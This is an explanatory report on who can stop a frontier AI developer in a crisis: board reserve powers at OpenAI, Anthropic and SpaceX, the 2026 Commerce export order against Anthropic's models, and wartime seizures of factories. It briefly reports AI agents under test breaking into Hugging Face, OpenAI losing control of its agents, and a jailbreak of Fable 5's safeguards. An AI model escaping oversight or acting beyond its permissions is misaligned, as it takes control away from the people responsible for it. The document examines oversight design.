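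Britain's Competition and Markets Authority got involved later, asking in December 2023 for comments on whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI amounted to a merger. It decided in March 2025 that it could not investigate under merger law, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control. Even a prompt decision would not have established who could stop OpenAI, because the review was about competition.

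### First steps for directors

Directors in a similar position may have only hours before the news gets out. The law does not require them to follow the order below, but each step makes the later ones easier. They should prepare as much as they can before they vote.

1. Establish who can validly vote. The usual mistakes are to count only the occupied seats towards the quorum, or to treat a majority's signatures as a decision. OpenAI's four directors signed a document while Altman and Brockman also had seats. Under Delaware's default rule, signatures are enough only if everyone signs, so a majority needs a properly called meeting too. The losing side may also have votes of its own. In a case that Laster (2013), in *Klaassen v. Allegro*, had to decide, a dismissed chief executive sued for a ruling that he still held the job, and claimed to have used his majority of the votes to remove two directors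 and fill three seats. At EMAK Worldwide, a director resigned in December 2009, and within three days a shareholder group claimed to have removed two more. Two factions then went to court over which of them controlled the board, as Justice Holland of the Delaware Supreme Court recounts. Directors who are sure of their position should fill any empty seats immediately. If OpenAI's four had added a couple of experienced people whom the staff and Microsoft trusted, they would have been harder to dismiss as amateurs.

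2. Secure the systems and the model weights. Someone the directors trust has to confirm who holds administrator access, stop anyone copying the weights out, and make sure that at least two people can halt a training run or an AI agent. Doing this after the announcement is too late, because an administrator loyal to the old chief executive will have had time to act. Doing it clumsily is dangerous as well. If the directors cancel every senior engineer's password, they may lock out the people who watch the models, while the models keep running. A temporary ban on copying weights and starting new runs is safer than a general lockout. Directors also have to know what a supplier already holds. Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology under its licence, and new passwords at OpenAI would not have changed that.

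3. Name an acting head. The candidate should hear the reasons, accept them and agree to defend them in front of the staff before the board votes. OpenAI's directors had Murati's evidence but evidently not her commitment. Their written resolution should set limits on the acting head's powers, including whether that person may rehire the executive who has just left. Replacing the acting head after two days is worse than starting with a less impressive one, since it suggests that the board has no plan. The new head's first calls should go to the main investor and the computing supplier, ideally shortly before the public announcement. There is a risk of a leak, but a supplier who learns of the change from the news may start making plans with the other side.

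4. Preserve the records. Secrecy before the vote can destroy the evidence that the directors need afterwards. Nearly two years after Sutskever sent his memo by disappearing email, lawyers at his deposition were still arguing over who had copies of a companion memo about Brockman. The company should suspend automatic deletion of messages, and a neutral outside lawyer should keep a copy of what the directors relied on. For an AI developer this includes the logs of training runs and of what its agents have done. Under Delaware law a sitting director may examine company records for any purpose reasonably related to the role, and if the company refuses, it has to prove to the court that the purpose is improper. A director who resigns in protest gives up that right, and often does so before making a list of what to keep.

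5. Notify the authorities. OpenAI's directors had no AI regulator to call in 2023. Developers now have reporting duties in California and elsewhere, but a split board is not in itself a reportable safety incident, so directors may have to volunteer the information. They tend to wait until they are certain who is in charge, by which time the dangerous period may be over. Another mistake is to send a long defence of their decision, which invites officials to take sides in the quarrel. A useful notice fits on a page. It names the acting head and the people who can halt the models, lists the training runs and agents still operating, and gives a telephone number that someone will answer at night.

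## Reserve powers written into company structures

Some developers decide in advance who takes over if internal oversight fails, so that nobody has to improvise as OpenAI's directors did in 2023. Anthropic's charter gives this power to a trust, and OpenAI's gives it to a nonprofit foundation, to use if needed. At SpaceX, which has owned Elon Musk's AI company xAI since February 2026, Musk has control.

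### Anthropic's seven seats

In 2023 Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with no financial interest in the company, and issued it Class T shares, which pay nothing but let the trustees choose directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trustees would choose one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually a majority of three.

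The founders' share came much later. A lawyer's comparison of the seven drafts of Anthropic's prospectus, in Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), found no mention of it in the first. A later draft added a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on ordinary shareholder business, however many other shares Anthropic sells. The share belongs to Founder LLC, a company made up of Anthropic's seven co-founders. Each of them has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express, so any four can decide.

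The board now has seven seats. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the trust elects four directors. The other three are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, the president and board chair; and a person Anthropic had not yet named when it filed. Ordinary shareholders also vote on these three seats, but the founders' 50.1% decides the result.

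The table shows who would control the seats if parts of this arrangement stopped working. The entries for an empty trust and a lapsed trust share rest on Delaware's default rules, which a company's charter can change.

| Situation | The trust's four seats | The other three seats |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and founders both functioning | Trustees | Any four founders |
| No trustees left | The four sitting directors, who stay on | Any four founders |
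| The trust's share lapses | Probably the founders, through the general vote | Any four founders |
| The founders' share lapses | Trustees | Ordinary shareholders |
| Both shares lapse | Ordinary shareholders | Ordinary shareholders |

If the trust had no trustees, the directors would still keep their seats. A Delaware director serves until a successor takes office, and normally only the class of shares that elected a director can remove them without cause. If one of the four left, the other three could choose the replacement. The company would then have a working majority of directors whom nobody could easily dismiss, which is fine if they are good but a serious problem if they are captured.

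Refilling the trust is harder. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, as Anthropic explained when it announced an appointment, so if none remain, nobody can choose a replacement. A court can usually appoint a trustee to a trust that has none, but that means waiting for a hearing. This is a realistic risk, since Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, counted only three trustees in mid-2026, although the design calls for five. They were Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health, Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve.

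If the trust's share lapsed, the ordinary rule that shareholders elect directors would let the founders fill all seven seats. Four people would then choose the whole board, including the directors who are supposed to check them. According to the prospectus, the share could also end up with someone who has no commitment to Anthropic's mission. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. Those provisions offer little protection, since only shareholders can enforce them.

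*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, cautions that one of the seats that make up the trust's majority is trickier than the others. Counting the majority was already a problem before Anthropic listed. In April 2026 the company announced that directors appointed by the trust were now a majority. Outsiders had to guess how it had counted them, and Kingston came to think that it had probably included Daniela Amodei. Another director, Jay Kreps, stepped down on 22 May. By Kingston's count, this left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, so the majority had become a possible deadlock within six weeks.

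### Changing or overruling the trust

The trust can also lose its powers by amendment. Under the 2023 terms, a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the trust exists to resist people with huge financial incentives and may have no real power if those people can override it.

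A later post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found that the charter of the time also required at least 75% of the directors to approve any charter amendment that altered the trust. With five directors, that meant four votes, including at least two of the three directors whom the trust would eventually elect. If the same rule applied to seven directors, it would take six votes, including at least three of the trust's four. The post described this as strong protection, though only for the charter. A separate trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published, might have provided another way to alter the trust.

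Listing the company changed who can overrule the trust. Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which carry no general vote. According to thezvi's reading, the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees vote on such special matters through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. The idea seems to be that people will vote with better judgment if they have given their gains away.

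This is an improvement if the threat is an outside investor who wants faster growth, but it is worse if the threat is the founders, because the trust would then mainly serve to restrain people who already hold half of what they need to remove the restraint. An alliance between chief executive and staff like the one that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 would have a legal route at Anthropic.

### If Anthropic's chief executive failed tomorrow

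Dario Amodei's sudden death or resignation would be fairly easy to handle. The board would choose a new chief executive, and the trust's four directors could outvote the rest if they agreed. Founder LLC would continue with six members. If they split three against three, the Class F share would vote in the same proportions as everyone else's shares, according to Legal 500. The public would then largely decide the vote, but the seven founders would also have a say because they together hold about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, counting options and some shares that Amodei votes for other people.

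Intervening would be harder if Amodei were still in office and were himself the problem. The trustees can't dismiss him, as NDTV Profit points out, and can only work through the board. They would first ask their four directors to act and replace any who refused. The four would then have to hold a valid meeting and vote. Four of seven is both a quorum and a majority, but if one of the trust's seats were empty, its three remaining directors could not form a quorum on their own, and the other directors could block the meeting by staying away. To keep this power usable, the trustees should therefore have a list of people ready to join the board at a day's notice.

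Trustees would also have to know that something was wrong, and they don't manage the company's daily operations. At OpenAI, even senior managers failed for weeks to grasp what their own staff had seen. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members, KSL reports, are Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both have run large organisations, but neither built his reputation in AI. The trust has a similar gap in expertise. Kingston thinks it is well equipped to judge foreign policy and economic disruption, but less so to judge whether a model is slipping out of control. Anthropic's announcement of Bernanke's appointment focused on workforces and economies.

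Even if the trustees got all of this right and installed a new chief executive by Friday evening, the new chief would still depend on other companies' computers. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud and $110 billion on Amazon's, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes. Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which give them even less formal say than ordinary investors have. Microsoft similarly had no formal say over who ran OpenAI.

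The founders' power has no expiry date, but it can end as founders leave Founder LLC. A founder leaves by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, and a transition begins once two or fewer founders or their successors remain. After the founders' share has gone, the board splits into three groups with staggered three-year terms. This protects the company against a hostile takeover, but ordinary shareholders facing a failed board would normally need two annual elections to replace most of the directors they elect. In an emergency, the trust would therefore be the only power holder able to act quickly.

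### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI's reserve power belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints and removes the directors of the company, OpenAI Group. The arrangement dates from a 2025 restructuring, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California also have rights over it. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, oversees safety practices across the organisation and can halt a model's release.

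The Foundation has the formal power to replace a failed company board in an afternoon, but the two boards are largely the same people. Of the Foundation's 11 directors, only two reportedly sit on its board alone. If the other nine make up the company's board, the two outsiders can change the outcome only when those nine are almost evenly divided. Suppose the nine vote 5–4 against stopping a dangerous training run. At the Foundation, the two outsiders could join the minority and win 6–5. If the nine had voted 6–3, the minority would still lose 6–5 with both outsiders' support.

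Nine of the Foundation's 11 board members also sit on the company's board, so asking the Foundation to dismiss that board would mean asking most of its own members to dismiss themselves. With all 11 present, the other two would need four of the nine to vote with them. If the company's board is captured or misinformed, the Foundation's board therefore is too. The only failure the Foundation has some chance of fixing is a deadlock on the company's board.

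The two outsiders would be more useful after a mass resignation. If all nine of the company's directors resigned, the company would have none and the Foundation would have two left. Delaware's default rule probably lets those two refill the Foundation's board without a quorum, and the Foundation could then appoint new directors for the company. The two could then act as a kind of successor for OpenAI, provided they had already agreed on whom to appoint.

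Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 fits this role. He joined the Foundation's board and the Safety and Security Committee but is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026). He is also very well qualified. He helped pioneer the training of models on human feedback while working at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and advised the US government's centre for testing AI models under two administrations. He was an Anthropic trustee in 2023, so he has now served on the reserve bodies of two competitors.

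In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) saw a real chance that people would soon lose control of AI for good, with disastrous results. He did not expect the industry's current course, OpenAI's included, to make that danger acceptably small. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months; his own guess was several months to several years. He asked the public to judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

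The committee is hard to judge by that standard. No published account describes it halting a release. If it never has, it may be effective, because managers fix problems they expect it to object to, or idle, because they bring it only models that are ready to ship. Outsiders could tell the difference if the committee published how often it had asked for changes or delays, without naming the models.

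The committee's power also takes effect late in a model's life. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were under test, and OpenAI was not about to release anything when staff let the test continue in June, so a veto over releases would not have applied. OpenAI has since added an earlier checkpoint. Its paper *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. If the committee could refuse at the first review, its power would cover much more of the period in which a model can do harm.

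### SpaceX and the single founder

The Straits Times observes that SpaceX's stock market listing in 2026 concentrated power in Musk, its chief executive, while Anthropic spreads its founders' power across seven people. Musk can order a halt without persuading a trust, a foundation or six colleagues. SpaceX would probably be the quickest of the three companies to stop if he saw a danger and wanted to.

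If the founder died tomorrow, the board would appoint a new chief executive, probably within days. His shares would normally pass to the executor of his estate, who would vote them until the heirs received them. Depending on the charter, founders' shares often lose their extra votes in the transfer. The new chief executive could then spend months answering to an executor whose duty is to the heirs or, if the extra votes were lost, to shareholders who have never had to choose a board before.

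Incapacity would be more awkward, because a founder in a coma still owns the shares, and nobody else can vote them without a power of attorney, a trust arrangement or a court-appointed guardian. The directors could replace him as chief executive in the meantime, but they would know he might recover and remove them.

It is worse still when a founder is present and healthy but makes bad decisions. Anthropic's trustees have a way around a bad chief executive, and OpenAI's Foundation has one on paper. When one person runs the company and also controls the votes that elect its directors, the board can dismiss him only as long as he chooses not to replace them. Stopping him against his will would therefore take someone outside the company.

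### Who stopped the work in 2026

There were occasions to use all these arrangements during the year. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, as Axios reported at the time. On 20 September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and it resumed on 1 October. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

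This is a real change from June, but it reveals little about the Foundation. The pauses came while OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny, and no published account credits the Safety and Security Committee with ordering either one. Christiano had been on the board for 11 days when the second pause began.

The halt system bears directly on working control because the company can rehearse it. But the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order, and in the July failure the long delay came before that. A successor therefore needs to know who may give the order. If only managers can, a new board or a Safety and Security Committee that has lost confidence in them will again have to ask an engineer for help.

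Anthropic's delay also came from its leadership. On 30 November Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the longest and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He also suspended the general release of new frontier models until the company's filters against misuse improve. The trust has not claimed any part in either decision.

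The delay surprised some close readers of the prospectus. In October, thezvi had concluded from it that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators but otherwise wait for the rest of the industry before slowing down. Amodei instead acted first. It is less clear how much he gave up, since smaller-scale research continues, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

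The executives in charge supported all of these pauses. A reserve power is meant for cases where the executives want to continue, and no one is known to have used one in 2026.

### Whether such a body would act against revenue

Halting Anthropic's operations would be expensive. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week, and most of its computing bills fall due whether or not it sells anything. thezvi reads its prospectus as treating AI that improves AI as essential to the business, and as warning that rivals will win if Anthropic doesn't develop it. Trustees who wanted to halt that research would have to take a step that the company has told investors could ruin it.

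Defenders can point out that Anthropic has already turned down money. It restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at hacking, and according to its filing it chose not to build image and video generators. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. NDTV Profit notes that Anthropic warned investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. Anthropic also had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, so its trustees would have little reason to believe that a pause of a few weeks would ruin the company.

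But the founders made these choices, so a good record is a reason to trust the founders, though it gives little evidence of what the trustees would do if the founders changed their minds. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the trust and the board as weak, opaque and open to investors' influence, and argues that Anthropic has never made clear how it would decide to stop scaling up its models. Amodei's delay partly answers this, since the company has now slowed down at least once, but Anthropic still hasn't shown how anyone other than Amodei would make that decision.

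Some critics, including Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, worry instead about guardians who can override investors in the name of a mission. Fortune (2026) reports that only three companies have ever installed such guardians inside a for-profit business: Ben & Jerry's, where the arrangement failed badly, OpenAI, which had a governance crisis in 2023, and Anthropic. Fried doesn't think OpenAI's restructuring has solved the problem.

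Three companies are too few to establish much. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman but lacked the means to make the dismissal last. That is a better argument for giving guardians people and equipment than for taking away their power.

Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, spent the weekend after Altman's dismissal telling anxious investors and customers that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought it could happen there. She told TheWrap, in *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that stability had been a key aim because the founders "don't want their company to fall apart".

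Israel's assurance was good news for investors, but it should worry anyone counting on the trust in an emergency. Each additional step between the trustees and the chief executive makes them less likely to fire him by mistake, but it also slows them down when they are right to fire him.

Fan and Nguyen, who compared the governance of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, propose that corporate law require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. The largest developers have since promised this voluntarily in the White House Accord. A legal requirement would apply to companies like SpaceX, whose founder has no need to create a rival to his own authority, but the committee would not be independent of him as long as he could replace its members.

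## Emergency orders from the government

The executive branch of a government can usually act faster than the other outsiders who might stop a founder with full control of his company, because a cabinet secretary can sign an order without waiting for a judge, a shareholders' meeting or a new law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic such an order about a day after a warning reached the administration. Within hours the company had switched off its two most capable models worldwide.

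Anthropic's internal oversight had not failed. Its directors were still in office, its chief executive was in charge, and its staff carried out his decisions. The episode is good evidence of how quickly and clumsily a government can stop a developer from outside, but it provides little evidence about whether officials could take over its oversight.

### The civilian powers

Commerce used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which its Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the country. The bureau's rules also cover "deemed exports", where releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The bureau can publish a rule and invite comments, which takes time, or it can send a single company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement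 at once. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for many American sanctions, reaches further in some ways. Once the president has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat, he can block dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services. But the Berman Amendment stops the president from using the act against "informational materials", such as publications and films. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a model's answers arguably belong in that category. The sanctions system also has no direct equivalent of the "is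 informed" letter.

Officials can also ask a company to act voluntarily. A request has no legal force, but the company may find it hard to refuse if the government has just punished a competitor as a warning to others.

### The order of 12 June

Commerce's licence requirement came as a surprise. Ten days earlier, on 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme, in which developers could show officials a powerful new model up to 30 days before release. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, notes that the executive order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

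| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warns the administration that Amazon researchers have found a way round Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | At 5:21 pm Anthropic receives Commerce's letter; within hours it disables both models for all users |
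| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| 18 June | Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, send Commerce 12 questions |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI limits its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group at the government's request |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the licence requirement for both Anthropic models |
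| 1 July | Fable 5 is available again worldwide |
| 7 July | Law360 reports that Legion has dropped its suit |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

The order required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use the models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

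American customers probably lost the models because of how Commerce drafted its order, and a narrower one might have spared them. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had generally exempted foreigners inside the United States from its controls on emerging technology, to spare American businesses. Some users could have evaded a ban based on location by disguising where they were, but online services already block whole countries, and few of them know their users' citizenship.

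The two sides disagree about how dangerous Amazon's discovery was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the technique could turn Fable 5 into a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as narrow and says it essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic also said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

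Anthropic later ran the examples from Amazon's report on other models. Several weaker models found the same software flaws, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the report's one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Amazon or the government could easily have repeated the test. The government published no findings of its own.

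The restriction ended through negotiation. Anthropic trained a new filter that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, then called CAISI and now CAISSI, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, technical staff to work with its evaluators, and computing power for its research.

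On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In public he was vaguer, crediting two weeks of work to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026), so other developers could not learn from his explanation what to fix.

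Legion's lawsuit ended without a ruling on the government's use of the power, so officials can try it again. The company sells legal technology, has employees in Canada, and said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it needed to build and run its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion described the harm to its business as "existential". Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after Commerce withdrew the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 2026).

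### The request to OpenAI

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 but did not order it to, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI first released the model to about 20 partners, and Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, but that going along with it was the best way to reach a wider release within weeks.

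OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely after 13 days. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that CAISI ran additional tests and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) describes GPT-5.6 as the first American frontier model that the government cleared for release in this way.

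OpenAI called its restriction voluntary, and Fortune (2026) contrasts it with what happened to Anthropic. The request did far less damage because nobody lost a service they already relied on. But OpenAI agreed to it two weeks after the government took a competitor's best models off the market, so it's hard to say how voluntary the decision was.

The practice soon spread from launches to customer access. In July CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the two companies' restricted cybersecurity models, a choice the companies had previously made themselves. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

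Informal pressure is harder to challenge than a bad order. Legion could ask a judge to cancel Commerce's letter, but a hospital or bank that the White House leaves off a partner list has no order to contest, and officials can say that the developer made the decision.

### The dispute over hosted models

Fable 5 is a hosted model, which means it runs on computers that Anthropic owns or rents, and customers reach it over the internet. When a user in Toronto sends a question and gets back an answer, the model weights stay on those computers. The Commerce Department treated that exchange as an export of the model.

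But the bureau said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions are still on its website, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring foreign remote access under export controls. As Rozenshtein observes, the House evidently thought the bill was necessary.

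Commerce's best answer is probably that access gradually gives the technology away through distillation. Someone who puts enough questions to a model can use its answers to train another model with some of the same abilities, and Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. An expert can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the bureau's rules don't count giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Distilling a model may well be easier than reconstructing source code, but that is a reason to change the rules, which Congress was already considering.

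Rozenshtein suggests that some answers could be controlled technology, because the rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items such as tools for cyberattacks. This theory would support blocking dangerous answers. To block a Canadian programmer's routine requests as well, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate routine requests from dangerous ones, which the parties disputed.

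Commerce also relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in listed countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual support to the fear of misuse by foreign intelligence services, but says a worldwide requirement on these grounds had no precedent. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Their 12 questions are in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026).

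Legion's broadest argument was the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect clear permission from Congress before they read a general statute as letting the executive decide a matter of vast economic or political importance. Rasser calls the doctrine central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling against the administration's emergency tariffs. Legion could argue that Congress never clearly authorised Commerce to switch off a service with hundreds of millions of users.

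The government can reasonably reply that Congress told officials in 2018 to control emerging technologies essential to national security, a description that fits frontier AI fairly well, and that judges usually defer more to the executive on security than on tariffs. This helps to show that a model can be a controlled technology, but Commerce would still have to show that a model is exported when it answers a question.

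The legal case for an order is much stronger for model weights. Rozenshtein considers them the cleanest fit because they are the technology itself. An order against sending them abroad would therefore be a fairly safe legal way to keep a collapsing developer from selling or moving its models overseas, though it wouldn't stop a thief. The order would not affect ordinary customers of a hosted model, but it could still shut out foreign employees.

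### Speed, secrecy and retaliation

The speed of the June order should impress even its critics. The government took Fable 5 down three days after its public release, while OpenAI needed about eight weeks that summer to understand what its own agents were doing. If a model really were helping attackers break into power stations, a government that had to wait for a hearing would act too late.

Officials may also know things that they can't publish. An intelligence agency might learn that a foreign service has started using a jailbreak, and a public explanation would reveal to that service how the agency found out. Nobody outside the government can rule out that it had such information in June. But the public evidence came from Amazon, and showing Anthropic what Amazon had found would not have exposed American spying.

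Amazon's role is awkward because it invests in Anthropic, rents it computers and sells AI services of its own. Its researchers may have acted exactly as a responsible partner should, and Anthropic later thanked the partners who worked on the problem. But a government that acts within a day on one company's report about another has little time to check whether the report is right.

The day after the order, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that having so few known facts was itself a bad sign for the rule of law. In a later article, it pointed out that the executive need not publish its reasons, meet any threshold before it acts, or offer an appeal. A president could use the same power against a company whose model he considers "too woke".

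A company can bring such an order before a court, so Cato goes too far when it adds that this is impossible. Legion did so in 11 days, and it could argue about the statute without knowing the secret facts. But a judge who finds that Commerce may control hosted models would then have to decide whether this one was dangerous, and a company that has never seen the evidence can't say much about that.

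Some people suspected retaliation, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens the suspicion a little, because it shows that officials were also worried about another company's model. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order after its own. The government could have cleared this up by publishing the standard it applied to both companies.

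In October, Emil Michael, a Pentagon official who helps lead the White House's AI task force, told The Information that the administration could use such measures on AI companies that do not cooperate. He cited the June controls as an example, according to SBS News' *백악관 SIF 공동의장 "정부 비협조 AI 기업 제어할 것"*. Cato considers this jawboning, in which officials use threats to get what they have no clear right to demand.

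Michael could fairly reply that voluntary commitments need some threat behind them, or companies will drop them when they become expensive. But his condition depends on whether a company cooperates with officials, which is a poor measure of safety. OpenAI cooperated that summer and still lost control of its agents, and a company that argues with officials about everything could still run a safe laboratory.

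### The five tests

The government's legal authority over hosted models is doubtful, but that may hardly matter in a short emergency. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it, and it ended before a judge could rule on it. The authority's narrow scope matters more. Export law let Commerce forbid certain people to use certain models, but not appoint a director or stop American staff from training the next model. If the danger comes from a training run inside the company, an export order may do nothing to stop it.

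Officials never controlled the models directly. They relied on Anthropic's managers, who told engineers to disable them. If Lutnick had written to OpenAI on the weekend of Altman's dismissal in 2023, he would first have had to work out which chief executive to address. A federal order might still have helped, because wilfully breaking export law is a crime for individuals as well as companies. An engineer who doubted an interim chief executive's authority might still have complied to avoid the risk of prison.

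Using existing legal powers in an AI emergency can also hamper the developer's response. For two weeks, until the Commerce Department exempted them on 26 June, Anthropic's foreign employees needed a licence to use Mythos 5. Rozenshtein warns that controls on foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A company can survive that when the fault is a narrow jailbreak, but if agents are escaping, the controls could lock out the people who know how to stop them.

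The government can competently assess AI systems, but only what developers show it. CAISI tested Anthropic's safeguards and ran extra tests on GPT-5.6 before the administration permitted its public release. Yet OpenAI's security alert of 27 June came the day after the limited release began, and the break-in at Hugging Face came two days after the public release. Officials were reviewing GPT-5.6 as a product for sale, while the failure occurred in the laboratory, and no published account suggests that they knew about the alert.

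The officials were independent of Anthropic, the company they were restraining, because it could neither dismiss them nor stop their pay. They were much less independent of politics, because the president can dismiss the commerce secretary at will and the secretary can do the same to the heads of CAISI. Rasser counts this as a reason to give the centre statutory protection.

The order was weakest on review and on setting an end date. Six days after it took effect, the House members were still asking what would persuade Commerce to lift it and who would decide. Rasser and others want Congress to create an agency whose emergency orders would lapse without independently confirmed findings. The freeze ended in June because Anthropic had managers who could commission a new filter, promise the government access and sign for the company. If a developer's board had resigned and two people claimed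 to be chief executive, officials could impose the same freeze just as fast but would have nobody to negotiate its end with.

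## Military control and state ownership

An export order can stop a company from serving its customers, but it doesn't put anyone else in charge, as a military takeover does. Between 1941 and 1945, the US Army took over private factories, railways and shops about 30 times and ran them until the president told it to give them back.

### The Army in the factories

*Industrialists in Olive Drab*, the official study by Ohly and Laurie, describes how the War Department stepped in quickly when some of the most serious labour disputes in American history threatened war production. At first President Roosevelt relied mainly on his powers as commander-in-chief and on a 1940 law that let him take plants whose owners refused to fill military orders. In June 1943 Congress gave him a clearer legal basis by passing the War Labor Disputes Act. It let him take over a plant or mine if a labour dispute threatened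 the war effort, but he had to return it within 60 days of normal production resuming.

When the US Army took over a plant, an officer usually arrived with a few lawyers, accountants and labour specialists, and asked the existing managers to carry on. This worked at North American Aviation, near Los Angeles, where a strike had stopped warplane production in June 1941. Soldiers cleared the pickets, the managers cooperated, and the Army left after just over three weeks.

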